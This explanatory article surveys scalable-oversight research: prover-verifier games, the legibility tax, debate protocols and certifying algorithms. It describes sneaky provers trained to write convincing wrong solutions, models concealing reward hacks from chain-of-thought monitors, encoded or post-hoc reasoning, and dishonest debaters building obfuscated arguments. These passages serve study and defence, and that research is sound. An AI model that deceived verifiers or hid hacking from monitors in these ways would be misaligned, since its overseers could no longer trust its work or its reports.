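# Optimizing AI outputs for checking by a weaker overseer: when the solution changes and when only the presentation does

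## Explaining a finished answer and choosing an answer that can be explained

AI systems now produce proofs, programs and plans that the people responsible for them could not have produced themselves, or not in the time available. Those people still have to decide whether to use the work. One response is to train the AI so that a less capable reader can check its output. This training may teach the AI to explain the same work better, but it may also lead the AI to produce different work because that work is easier to explain. It can also go wrong if the AI learns to hide whatever the reader objected to or to make its errors convincing.

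The reader here is a weak overseer, a person or smaller model that must judge work it could not have produced itself. The wider research problem is called scalable oversight, and *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) frames it around AI that may exceed the abilities of a "human (or otherwise weak) evaluator". Lack of skill is only part of the difficulty. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, argue that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human reviewers long before the output exceeds expert understanding. They cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, and in leading open-source AI projects they found more code and fewer human review comments per line. A programmer who could have written any of the files but has no time to read them all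 is in much the same position as a weak overseer.

Most of the training at issue is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a scoring rule gives each attempt a number (the reward), and the training procedure adjusts the model so that high-scoring kinds of attempt become more common. The score may rise for reasons the developers did not intend. If the reward depends on an overseer's approval, anything that wins approval becomes more common, whether or not it is a good explanation. Many models also write text while reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. An overseer may read the answer, the chain of thought or both.

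### Two optimization problems

*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen et al., 2024) gives the example of a very capable AI that might write a sorting program that runs efficiently but is hard for people to read. If an engineer has to approve the program, the AI could keep the algorithm and add comments, better variable names and a worked case. This changes only the presentation, meaning the words and layout used to show a given solution to the overseer. The AI could also replace the algorithm with a plainer, slower one, which is a different solution.

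Write $V(s)$ for the value of a solution $s$, for instance the probability that it is right, and $C(s,p)$ for how well the overseer can check it under presentation $p$. Explaining a finished answer means solving two problems in order:

$$s^{*}=\arg\max_{s} V(s), \qquad p^{*}=\arg\max_{p} C(s^{*},p).$$

Choosing an answer that can be explained means solving one problem over both at once:

$$\max_{s,\,p}\;\bigl[\,V(s)+w\,C(s,p)\,\bigr],$$

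where the weight $w$ sets how much value the developer would give up for a unit of checkability. Let $\bar C(s)$ be the best checkability that any presentation of $s$ can reach. A rival solution $s'$ then beats the most valuable one exactly when

$$w\,\bigl[\bar C(s')-\bar C(s^{*})\bigr] > V(s^{*})-V(s').$$

If the most valuable solution is also at least as explainable as every other, it scores highest under both formulas, and asking for checkability doesn't reduce the value of the chosen solution. Otherwise, $\bar C(s^{*})$ limits what rewriting can achieve, and a different solution scores highest when $w$ is large enough.

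Checkability has two parts, completeness and soundness. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) defines them for a "prover", which writes solutions, and a "verifier", which judges them. Completeness holds if the verifier accepts the prover's solution whenever its answer is correct. Soundness holds if the verifier rejects every solution with an incorrect answer, including one written to fool it. Kirchner and colleagues had used a stricter completeness condition that also required the prover to answer every problem correctly. Kim and Lee object that a model can fail on some problems and still give correct, checkable proofs on others. Their definition keeps $V$ and $C$ separate, as the two formulas require. In practice, researchers settle for approximate completeness and soundness. They often measure legibility, which is how easily a reader can follow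 a solution and spot its errors, by the accuracy of time-limited judges.

### An invented example

In this example with made-up numbers, an AI can try to solve a class of problems by Method A, which is right 90% of the time, or by Method B, which is right 80% of the time. The overseer can confirm 60% of Method A's correct answers after the best possible rewriting, and 95% of Method B's. She accepts no wrong answers, so soundness is perfect and the methods differ only in accuracy and completeness.

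Out of 100 problems, Method A gives 90 right answers, and the overseer confirms 54 of them. Method B gives 80, and she confirms 76. Switching from A to B therefore gives 10 fewer right answers but 22 more that are both right and confirmed. Whether the switch is worthwhile depends on what she does with the answers she doesn't confirm.

| What the overseer does with unconfirmed answers | Right answers per 100, Method A | Right answers per 100, Method B |
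|---|---|---|
| Uses them all anyway | 90 | 80 |
| Uses a random half of them | 72 | 78 |
| Discards them | 54 | 76 |
| Solves those problems herself, without error | 100, after redoing 46 | 100, after redoing 24 |

Method A does better only if she uses more than about 69% of the answers she could not confirm. Of Method A's 46 unconfirmed answers, 36 are right, compared with 4 of Method B's 24, so her failure to confirm a Method A answer is weak evidence that it is wrong. The assumption that she never accepts a wrong answer matters a good deal, because Method B gives her twice as many wrong answers (20 against 10), and an overseer who sometimes accepts errors would lose part of Method B's gain.

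The row in which she redoes the work resembles a formal model from research on human-AI teams. In *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020) modeled a person who either accepts a classifier's recommendation or solves the case herself, which subtracts $\lambda$ from her score. A correct decision adds 1 and a mistake subtracts $\beta$. If she is right with probability $a$ when working alone, she does best to accept whenever the classifier's confidence is at least $a-\lambda/(1+\beta)$. Their main experiments assume that she never errs alone, that solving a case subtracts 0.5 and that a mistake subtracts 1, so the threshold is 75%. She ignores the classifier below the threshold, so its accuracy there doesn't matter, and training can sacrifice it to gain reliable, confident answers on other cases.

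On a synthetic dataset designed to show the effect, a linear classifier trained this way lost 16.5 points of accuracy while the team's realized utility rose from 0.593 to 0.654. Across twelve comparisons on synthetic and real data, expected utility, computed from the classifier's own confidence, rose in ten, but realized utility rose in only three, all on synthetic data. In predicting hospital deaths, realized utility fell from 0.800 to 0.765. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) reported team accuracy up to 9% higher with a set of specialized models, each less accurate alone than the standard model. A less accurate AI can therefore make a better partner for an overseer, but training it to increase expected utility does not reliably increase realized utility.

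### The legibility tax

Researchers call the accuracy lost in such a trade a legibility tax. It is the gap in accuracy between a model trained to be both correct and checkable and one trained only to be correct. Kirchner and colleagues used the phrase for a gap they measured on grade-school mathematics, citing Jan Leike's essay *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022), which describes the idea but doesn't use the phrase. Leike, who led safety work at OpenAI, was distinguishing types of alignment tax, an older term for any extra cost of aligning an AI system. Wiktionary traces that term to a 2019 talk by Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky.

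Leike distinguishes performance taxes, development taxes and time-to-deployment taxes. A capability carries a performance tax if the more aligned model scores lower on it than the unaligned model. Development taxes cover researchers' time, compute and payment for human feedback, and time-to-deployment taxes are delays before deployment. The legibility tax is a performance tax. A developer who avoids it by training a second model to write the explanations takes on some development tax instead.

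He also proposes measuring a performance tax by how much extra computing the aligned model would need at the time of use to get back up to $Z$. If the model must always generate two attempts and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. He gives 40% as the tax for four attempts on a tenth of all tasks, but a commenter on *Jan Leike on three kinds of alignment taxes* pointed out that it is 30%, because total computing is 4 × 10% + 1 × 90% = 130% of the original. The tolerable tax depends on the setting. Leike thinks even 10% might be prohibitive for a company selling access to a model in a competitive market, while a tenfold or hundredfold tax might be acceptable for AI systems doing alignment research, depending on how much work they had to do.

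The legibility tax is an incomplete measure of the effect of making answers easier to check. In the invented example, it is 10 points whatever the overseer does with unconfirmed answers, so it counts the lost accuracy but not the 22 extra answers she can confirm. A measured gap also doesn't show why accuracy fell. The model may have moved to methods that are easier to check but less often right. It may also have reasoned worse because it had to use the same text to find the answer and to convince the verifier, a possibility Kirchner and colleagues raise about their own result.

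### Answer, method and computation

"Keeping the solution fixed" can mean keeping the final answer, the method, or the internal computation that produced them. Fixing one of these still allows the others to change.

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), the company's plain-language account of the Kirchner work, gives sample outputs in which only the presentation changes. The problem asks for the age of Shawna's father, who is five times as old as Shawna, who is three times as old as Aliya, who is 3. Before training for checkability, the model multiplies 3 by 3 and then 9 by 5, and answers 45 in two terse lines. After five rounds of training, it does the same calculation but adds a sentence before each step stating whose age comes next. The method would have changed if the model had instead worked out that the father is fifteen times Aliya's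 age and multiplied 15 by 3 to get the same answer.

Kim and Lee propose training one model to solve problems, freezing it, and training a second model, the translator, to rewrite its solutions in a form the verifier can check. They call the translator "faithful" if its final answer matches the solver's. The translator could meet that condition with different reasoning that reaches the same answer, so "answer-preserving translation" is a more exact name. Written reasoning is usually called faithful only if it reflects what actually produced the answer.

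That stronger property can fail even when a single model writes both the reasoning and the answer. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) recounts that Anthropic traced the internal circuits of Claude 3.5 Haiku and found cases where the model had already been given an answer and wrote plausible reasoning toward it instead of describing the computation it had performed. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) distinguishes three ways the written reasoning can differ from the computation. In post-hoc reasoning, the model reaches its answer before or early in the chain of thought and then writes a justification. In internalized reasoning, it computes while producing text that doesn't express the computation. In encoded reasoning, the words carry information through a private convention, such as a codebook.

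*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) gives evidence of computation that leaves no readable trace. Many of the 13 recent models tested answered synthetic problems more accurately after a string of irrelevant filler text that was the same for every problem. The paper does not claim that models use this ability to evade oversight in realistic settings.

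How much of this matters depends on what the overseer wants to know. A valid proof is valid however the model found it, and Kirchner and colleagues deliberately define legibility to exclude how the prover reasoned. An overseer who wants to know why a model acted, or what it will do in an untested case, needs the computation or some reliable sign of it. Evidence also gets harder to obtain with each level. Anyone can compare two final answers, but comparing methods takes a competent reader. Comparing computations takes experiments on the model or probes of its internal activity, like those *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) used to detect rationalized reasoning when the text gave a false account.

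### Five effects of pressure for checkability

The benign effect is clearer wording, which helps the overseer judge the solution better while the answer and method stay the same. An experimenter can test for this by showing judges the old and new presentations of the same solutions, some right and some wrong. The new wording counts as clearer if judges accept more of the right solutions without accepting more of the wrong ones.

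Approval rates can rise because the wording is clearer or because judges are being persuaded to accept wrong answers. Distinguishing the two requires measuring whether judges accept more wrong answers, using an answer key they have not seen. OpenAI's samples include output from a model rewarded for errors that convince the verifier. An early version says that 5 times 9 is 36. A later version makes Shawna five times Aliya's age instead of three times, then multiplies correctly to reach 75, so a reader who checks only the arithmetic will accept the answer. This effect can occur even when the developer doesn't ask for errors. When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded only the verifier's approval, the model eventually gave mostly wrong answers.

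The other effects concern how a model's chain of thought relates to its behavior. The standard test case is reward hacking, where a model scores well on the training reward without doing the intended task, for example by writing code that passes only the tests the model can see. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) sorts the possibilities into a grid.

| | Code does the task | Code hacks the tests |
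|---|---|---|
| Reasoning shows no hacking | Ordinary solution | Concealed hack |
| Reasoning describes hacking | Hack described but not carried out | Open hack |

Suppose a model starts with concealed hacks. Under revelation, it keeps using the same hacks, but its reasoning now shows them. Under replacement, it switches to ordinary solutions, so both its reasoning and its behavior change. Concealment is the reverse of revelation, in which a model that hacks openly keeps behaving the same way but shows less of it in its reasoning.

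Distinguishing revelation, concealment and replacement requires two measurements. Tests that the model never sees show how often its code hacks, regardless of what its reasoning looks like. A monitor that reads only the chain of thought shows how many of those hacks can be detected from the reasoning. In both revelation and concealment, the rate of hacking stays the same, but the monitor catches a larger share of hacks in revelation and a smaller share in concealment. In replacement, the rate of hacking falls. A developer who has only the monitor will see fewer warnings under both replacement and concealment, and could mistake a model that has learned to hide its hacking for one that has stopped.

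Overall rates can also mix the effects, since a model may give up some hacks and describe the rest more openly. Anwar and colleagues therefore add a test that holds the reasoning fixed by giving the retrained model's chains of thought to the original model, which then writes the code. If the original model now writes correct programs, the improvement came from the retrained model's reasoning, not from a change in how that model turns reasoning into code.

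## When theory predicts that checkability is free and when it predicts a cost

Whether checkability involves a tradeoff depends on the task and on what the overseer lacks. The AI can supply any facts she is missing, but the problem is harder if she has all the facts and lacks the time or skill to verify the solution.

### Correcting the map or changing the route

*Balancing Explicability and Explanations* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2017) considers an overseer who lacks only facts. A robot plans with one model of its task, and a human supervisor judges the plan with another. Each model lists the possible actions, their costs and requirements, the starting situation and the goal. If the models differ, the robot's lowest-cost plan may look wasteful or impossible to the supervisor. The robot can keep that plan and correct her model (explanation), or carry out a higher-cost plan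 that she already expects (explicable planning). The solution here is the plan, so explanation changes only the presentation, while explicable planning changes the solution.

Their method chooses a plan $\pi$ and a set of corrections $E$ together, by minimizing

$$|E|+\alpha\,\bigl[C(\pi)-C^{*}\bigr],$$

where $|E|$ is the number of corrections, $C(\pi)$ is what the plan really costs and $C^{*}$ is the cost of the cheapest plan. The robot must be able to execute $\pi$, and $\pi$ must be a cheapest plan in the supervisor's model once she has accepted the corrections. The parameter $\alpha$ sets how many corrections the robot would make to avoid one unit of extra cost. At $\alpha=0$ it picks whichever plan needs the fewest corrections, however expensive. When $\alpha$ is large enough, it keeps its best plan and explains it. So $\alpha$ works in the opposite direction from the weight $w$ on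 checkability in the earlier formula.

One of their cases is a search robot in a partly collapsed building. The supervisor has the old map and expects a route that rubble now blocks. The robot's easiest route runs through a gap that the collapse opened. Justifying it takes three corrections to her map, because two stretches are newly passable and the expected route is closed. The robot could instead clear the rubble from another corridor on her map, which takes more work but needs only the last of these corrections. If clearing the corridor takes $k$ more units of work, the objective is 3 for the easiest route and $1+\alpha k$ for the cleared corridor, so the robot keeps the easiest route whenever $\alpha>2/k$.

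Chakraborti and colleagues also had 27 people play the supervisor on a series of maps. The plans they saw differed widely in cost.

| Type of plan | Average corrections | Average plan cost |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's cheapest plan | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Balanced plan | 1 | 8.5 |
| Plan the person expects | none | 16 |

If these were three options for a single task, the robot would choose the expected plan for $\alpha$ below about 0.13, the balanced plan from there to 0.5, and the plan that is best on its own map above 0.5. The averages come from different sets of maps, so these thresholds only illustrate the trade-off. Participants could give up a few points to get an explanation. They requested explanations about as often for balanced plans as for plans that were best on the robot's map, so the balanced plans shortened the explanations but didn't look any more sensible to participants. Participants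 requested an explanation about a third of the time even when the plan was the best one on their own map.

That last result conflicts with the theory's assumption that the supervisor has the same computing power as the robot. Under that assumption, she recognizes the best plan as soon as she has the right facts, so a full explanation always works and its only drawback is its length. A weak overseer could accept all three corrections and still be unable to tell whether the robot's route was the shortest.

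### When many solutions are nearly as good

If no explanation gets the overseer to follow the best solution, the loss in quality is the difference between that solution and the best one she can follow. There is a well-known argument in statistics that this difference is often small. Leo Breiman observed that a finite dataset usually supports many different models of about equal accuracy, which he called the Rashomon effect. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin concluded from this that a large set of accurate models often contains at least one that people can understand.

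Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the set exactly. For a class of models $F$, with training error $\hat L$ and best model $\hat f$, the Rashomon set is

$$\{\,f\in F:\ \hat L(f)\le \hat L(\hat f)+\theta\,\},$$

where $\theta$ is the extra error the user will tolerate. If the set contains an understandable model, choosing it adds at most $\theta$ to the training error.

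Simple functions, such as polynomials of low degree, can often approximate complicated ones to within some distance. If the Rashomon set contains a whole ball of functions with that radius, it also contains a simple function. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) attributes the set's large size to noise in the world. For example, a hospital's records don't fully determine which patients will be readmitted, so many different rules predict readmission about equally well.

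The argument therefore holds only when the task has noisy outcomes, the user can tolerate slightly more error, and a class of understandable models closely approximates the good ones. Semenova and colleagues suggest a simple test of whether the search is worthwhile: run several very different learning algorithms on the data. If they all perform about equally well, the Rashomon set is probably large. On all 52 public datasets the researchers tried, allowing more complex decision trees or polynomials reduced the best model's training error at first but barely changed it beyond some point. The effect may extend beyond tabular data, since *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes image-recognition networks that classify by comparing cases and match the accuracy of unconstrained networks.

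Even where the argument holds, it implies that a different solution is available with little loss of accuracy, and that solution may give different answers. Two models that are each right on 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases may disagree on as many as 20 of them. The argument is also little help with exact problems. If a theorem's only known proof is hard to follow, there is no noise in the data to make a simpler proof likely. Even when a simple model exists, it may be hard to find. Semenova and colleagues point out that finding the best sparse model can be NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

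### Answers that come with a certificate

Some exact problems allow a stronger result, in which the overseer can verify the best answer without understanding how the program found it. *Certifying algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2011) surveys programs that output a witness with every answer, which is an easily checked proof that no bug has corrupted that answer.

The standard example is matching. Suppose a program has four workers and must fill as many of four jobs as possible. Each worker can take one job, and each job needs one worker. The program returns three pairs: Ana with job 1, Ben with job 2 and Dana with job 3. Cem and job 4 are left over, so the overseer may wonder whether a better assignment would have filled all four jobs.

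The program also returns a witness, the set {job 1, job 2, Dana}. This set is a vertex cover, meaning that every possible pairing includes at least one of its members.

| Worker | Jobs the worker can do | Member of the cover in each pairing |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1, 2 | job 1, job 2 |
| Ben | 1, 2 | job 1, job 2 |
| Cem | 1, 2 | job 1, job 2 |
| Dana | 2, 3, 4 | job 2, Dana, Dana |

The overseer checks the nine possible pairings against the table. She reasons that each pair in any assignment includes at least one member of the cover, and that two pairs can't share a member because nobody takes two jobs and no job goes to two people. The cover has three members, so no assignment can have more than three pairs. In general, $|M|\le|C|$ for every matching $M$ and every vertex cover $C$, and if the sizes are equal, the matching is as large as possible.

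Soundness depends only on that inequality. If a faulty program had returned only two pairs, it would have needed a cover with two members, and none exists. Completeness depends on Dénes Kőnig's theorem that a two-sided matching problem always has a cover the same size as its largest matching. Mehlhorn stresses in his lecture slides, *Certifying Algorithms*, that the user needs to understand only the inequality, not why such a cover exists. Here the final answer is the solution, and the witness doesn't change it. Developers do more work to write a program that produces witnesses, which is a development tax in Leike's terms, but they lose no accuracy.

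Whether an optimal solution has a witness that is easy to check depends on the structure of the problem. If any two people can form a pair, a vertex cover can fail to prove that a matching is the largest possible. For example, three people who are all willing to work with one another can form only one pair, but it takes two of them to cover the three possible pairings. Jack Edmonds found a different witness for that case, but nobody has found one for many other problems.

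Planning a delivery route is one of these. Suppose an AI proposes a round trip of 412 km through 20 addresses. Anyone can check the length by adding up the legs. To confirm that no trip is shorter by comparing every trip, the overseer would have to consider about $6\times10^{16}$ orders. No known method gives a short, easily checked proof of optimality for every set of addresses. If one did, then whenever a problem's "yes" answers have short, easily checked proofs, its "no" answers would have them too. Most complexity theorists doubt that this is true, which they write as NP = coNP.

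The AI can still keep the route and prove a weaker claim about its length. Removing one leg from a round trip leaves a network that connects all the addresses, so no round trip can be shorter than the shortest connecting network, which a computer can find quickly. If that network measures 330 km, the proposed route is at most 25% longer than the best one. The 330 km bound is the same for every route, so the shortest route also gets the tightest guarantee, and the AI has no reason to switch to another. But the overseer may have the best possible route without being able to confirm it.

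### Adding an opponent

A second AI could help her by looking for a shorter route. If it finds one, she only has to work out the lengths of the two routes and compare them. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) builds a training method on this idea. Two AIs answer a question and take turns making short statements, and then a human judge picks the winner. Training rewards each AI only for winning. In the paper's example, a judge who hears that she should go to Alaska on vacation can't tell whether somewhere better exists. But if she can rank any two destinations, and the opponent always names a better one when there is one, the first AI can win only by starting with the best.

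"AI safety via debate" uses complexity theory to describe how far debate extends a judge's reach. The judge is a polynomial-time procedure $H$, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question $q$. On its own, it can decide the problems in the class P. If one AI supplies a witness $x$, the judge can confirm answers of the form $\exists x\,H(q,x)$, which gives the class NP and includes certificates like the one for matching. Adding an opponent who replies with $y$ extends the form to $\exists x\,\forall y\,H(q,x,y)$, meaning that some claim $x$ survives every reply $y$. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate reaches PSPACE, the problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes.

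Their example of counting primes shows how a weak judge can decide such a large question. Suppose Alice claims there are 7 primes below 16, when there are 6.

1. She has to split her total, and says that 4 are below 8 and 3 are from 8 to 15. Bob knows that the second range has only 2, so he challenges it.
2. Alice says that 8 to 11 has 1 prime and 12 to 15 has 2. Bob challenges the second range again.
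3. Alice says that 12 to 13 has 1 and 14 to 15 has 1. Bob challenges the second range.
4. Alice says that 14 is not prime and 15 is. Bob challenges 15, and the judge sees that it is 3 times 5.

The judge has only added small numbers and tested one of them. Each round halves the range, so a debate about all numbers below $2^{n}$ takes $n$ rounds. If Alice's total had been right, she could have answered every challenge truthfully and won.

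Irving and colleagues base the method on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They hope that, if this is true, debaters at equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing strategy, will be about as capable as AIs trained with no safety measures. There would then be almost no legibility tax. But the PSPACE result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. In the example, Bob could win the debate because he knew how many primes were in each range.

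### Flaws that neither side can find

Real debaters don't have unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), ran debates between people and found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, which they call an obfuscated argument. Their simple example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A fast test shows that it has factors without revealing what they are. A dishonest debater claims that it has none, and splits this into the claims that it has no factor below some number $X$ and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false but can't say which, because that would require knowing something about the factors that he has no practical way to compute.

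Barnes and Christiano don't think this case would fool a careful judge, because the two arguments look so different. They were more worried by physics problems, where they could construct obfuscated arguments for every question they studied. The dishonest debater picks a subclaim that would support her answer either way, and that is probably true if her answer is right and about 50% likely if it is wrong. She then defends the subclaim the same way. After many repetitions, she is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

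The judge can't easily distinguish a long argument with a false step from an honest one. If one step in 1,000 is false, checking 50 steps at random finds it only 5% of the time. The rest of the time, she sees 50 true steps, as she would in a sound argument. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search for errors or robust enough that it would take many errors to make it wrong.

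An honest AI can also struggle to make its answers checkable. An expert may be justifiably 90% confident in an answer but unable to write, in reasonable time, an argument that a layperson can check step by step. Her confidence may rest on concepts and experience that the layperson lacks. To win a debate, she would need a different, much longer argument than the one that convinced her. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* makes the same point about AI. The version of a computation that a human can judge may be far too long to produce, even when the AI's own version is short. Better wording does little to help, because the argument's length limits checkability.

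### Estimating where the error is

One way to protect the honest side is to require the complete argument from the start. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) does this, and an honest debater with limited computing can then win. For a program, that would mean documenting every part fully enough to answer any plausible criticism. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) try to avoid this work by giving the two debaters different jobs. The prover, Alice, divides her claim into subclaims. The estimator, Bob, estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true, but doesn't have to find the false one. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether his estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim until a human judges the final one. Alice's reward increases with the error in Bob's estimates, but only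 if she gets the direction right.

Suppose Alice obfuscates by dividing a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can be certain that the claim is false while giving each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. Whichever subclaim Alice picks is probably true, so his estimate is off by only 0.1. If she does the same at the next level, his estimate is off by at most 0.01, so she gains almost nothing from a flaw that she can't find herself.

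The guarantee for honest provers requires stability. A decomposition is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most $\rho\epsilon$. For example, suppose a claim is true if most of the 99 papers on a topic support it. If 66 support it, 17 of them would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so $\rho$ is about 4. If only 50 support it, a single error is enough, so $\rho$ is 50. In a proof where every step is necessary, $\rho$ equals the number of steps.

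For a debate with $d$ levels, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two bounds on Alice's expected payoff. If she knows the answers and has a stable decomposition, she can secure at least

$$\frac{1}{\rho^{\,d+1}}$$

whatever Bob does. And for any strategy she adopts, there is a Bob, needing only moderately more computing than she does when the number of subclaims per step is small, who holds her to at most

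$$\frac{\Pr[\text{Alice is right}]}{\rho^{\,d+1}}+\eta,$$

where $\eta$ is a small error that Bob can reduce with more computing. A prover who is right 80% of the time therefore gets at most about 80% of what an honest one can secure. The first version of the paper defined stability differently, and its main theorem contained an error. The version of July 2026 corrects both.

The second bound doesn't require stability, so an obfuscated argument fails even if it is fragile. But a correct argument can also fail if it is fragile. Alice may know the answer to every subclaim and still lose because she has no stable way to divide the problem. This loss of completeness affects what training rewards. If a right answer has both a fragile argument and a robust one, Alice gets more reward for the robust one, so only the presentation changes. If an AI can choose what to propose, the same incentive should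 favor a proposal with many independent supports over a better one that depends on a long chain of steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving mathematical subclaims to machine-checked proofs and using debate for conclusions that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence. Long arguments that need every step and can't be machine-checked would still take a lot of work to verify.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a later protocol that removes some of these limitations. Bob can win immediately by showing that Alice's decomposition is too fragile. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that depend on how much each one matters to the conclusion. If Alice's original claim is false, he catches her with probability at least $\rho^{-d}$ per debate. If each claim splits into 99 subclaims over $d=3$ levels and $\rho=4$, that probability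 is at least 1 in 64, even though the complete argument has about 970,000 final subclaims. Under this protocol, honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and the guarantee covers every individual question. By contrast, prover-estimator debate guarantees correctness only on average, and only if Bob can adapt to a strategy that Alice has already fixed.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better while it treats human judgment as a black box that it can consult but not look inside. Even with an honest assistant and the whole argument in view, a checker needs on the order of $\rho^{d}$ human judgments. Better debate rules therefore can't remove the need for extra human judgments when arguments are fragile, unless researchers learn something about how people reach their judgments.

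### Whether training finds the honest strategy

A proof that an honest winning strategy exists doesn't show that training will find it. In prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that a suitable Bob exists by describing a procedure for constructing one, but nobody could run it because each step needs the true answers.

Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, point out that earlier theory mostly analyzed debates in which the debaters already know the judge's rules. In their model, the debaters get one verdict per debate and have to learn from these verdicts how the judge decides, without ever seeing the correct answers. The researchers found problems that opposing debaters can't learn but that cooperating debaters can learn after a fixed number of mistakes. The incentive to win, which makes debate work in the earlier theory,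 can therefore prevent learning.

Errors by the judge make matters worse. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct answer after each guess, $k$ wrong labels lead to about $k$ extra mistakes, plus terms that grow more slowly. Lechner and colleagues construct debate problems in which the best learner makes at most $d$ mistakes with a perfect judge ($d$ here counts mistakes, not levels), but every learner makes a number proportional to $d\times k$ if the judge gets $k$ verdicts wrong. A judge who is rarely wrong can therefore train an AI that is wrong much more often. Honest skills are also not necessarily the easiest to learn. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes language models trained by debate. Convincing the judge of a true solution after the opponent had given a flawed one appeared considerably harder for them to learn than exploiting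 the judge's blind spots.

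## Training a strong model to convince a small verifier

Only experiments can show whether training finds checkable solutions and how much accuracy the model loses by producing them. Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI published the first measurement of a legibility tax in July 2024. They trained a large language model to write solutions to grade-school mathematics problems that a much smaller model could check, and then had people check the solutions under a time limit.

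### Learning how to check

The design goes back to *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), which used small neural networks and yes-or-no questions. Training rewarded the verifier for answering correctly and the prover for getting the verifier to answer "yes", whether or not that was correct. This encouraged the prover to help the verifier when the right answer was "yes" and to mislead it when the right answer was "no".

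In one task, the verifier had to decide whether an image of red and blue squares contained a plus sign of a certain color, but could look at only part of the image. The prover learned to send the coordinates of the plus sign. If there was none, it sent the coordinates of the patch that looked most like one, and the verifier looked there and answered "no".

A verifier can score well in training without checking anything if honest and dishonest messages differ in some irrelevant way. To rule this out, Anil and colleagues froze the verifier and kept training the prover against it. The verifier almost never accepted a false claim. When they ran the same test on a verifier trained with a prover that always cooperated, that verifier was fooled every time.

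Anil and colleagues also showed that the order of play matters. If the prover commits to a strategy first, it does best by sending messages that carry no information, since the verifier would use any real information to catch false claims. If both commit at once, they can get stuck where the verifier ignores all messages and the prover has no reason to send useful ones. The game works as intended if the verifier commits first, before seeing any question, and the prover then responds as well as it can. Game theorists call this stable outcome a Stackelberg equilibrium led by the verifier. Anil and colleagues proved that reaching one is necessary and sufficient for a complete and sound way of checking.

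### The two roles and their rewards

In Kirchner and colleagues' version, the prover has to find the answer as well as defend it. One model plays two roles, depending on its prompt. It should convince the verifier in both, with correct solutions in the helpful role and incorrect ones in the sneaky role.

For a problem $x$ and a written solution $z$, let $c(x,z)$ be 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise, and let $v(x,z)$ be the verifier's score, from 0 to 1. Let $z_h$ and $z_s$ be the helpful and sneaky solutions. In these terms, their stricter form of completeness and their form of soundness are:

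- **Completeness:** for every problem, $c(x,z_h)=v(x,z_h)=1$.
- **Soundness:** for every problem and every solution $z$ that a prover from the same model family could write, $c(x,z)=0$ implies $v(x,z)=0$.

Soundness covers only provers from the same family because the practical question is whether to trust one particular kind of AI. The verifier tries to minimize its average error over both roles,

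$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_x\bigl[\ell(v(x,z_h),c(x,z_h))\bigr]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_x\bigl[\ell(v(x,z_s),c(x,z_s))\bigr],$$

where the loss $\ell$ is zero only if the score matches the truth. The prover receives $r(v,q)$, where $q=1$ if the solution fits its role (right when helpful, wrong when sneaky) and $q=0$ if it doesn't. The reward has to satisfy two conditions. Any solution that fits the role must earn more than any that doesn't, and among solutions that fit, a higher score from the verifier must earn more.

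Kirchner and colleagues proved that, under these rules, completeness and soundness hold exactly when the players are at a verifier-led equilibrium. If both properties hold, the helpful prover gets the highest possible reward and the verifier makes no errors. The sneaky prover can't improve either, because its role requires a wrong solution and every wrong solution scores zero. Conversely, at such an equilibrium, the helpful prover must give right answers, because it could gain by switching from a wrong one. No wrong solution can score above zero, because the sneaky prover would use it and the verifier would be making avoidable errors.

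The proof allows the prover to be any fixed rule that assigns a solution to each problem, including one that solves them all. It also places no limit on what the verifier can compute, so the theorem doesn't show that a *weak* verifier could check the solutions. Anil and colleagues, by contrast, assumed that the rules their verifier could learn included a good check. Real language models also don't follow a fixed rule of this kind, since they write different solutions on different attempts. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) showed that the link between equilibrium and valid checking in Anil's game can break when the players aren't restricted to fixed rules.

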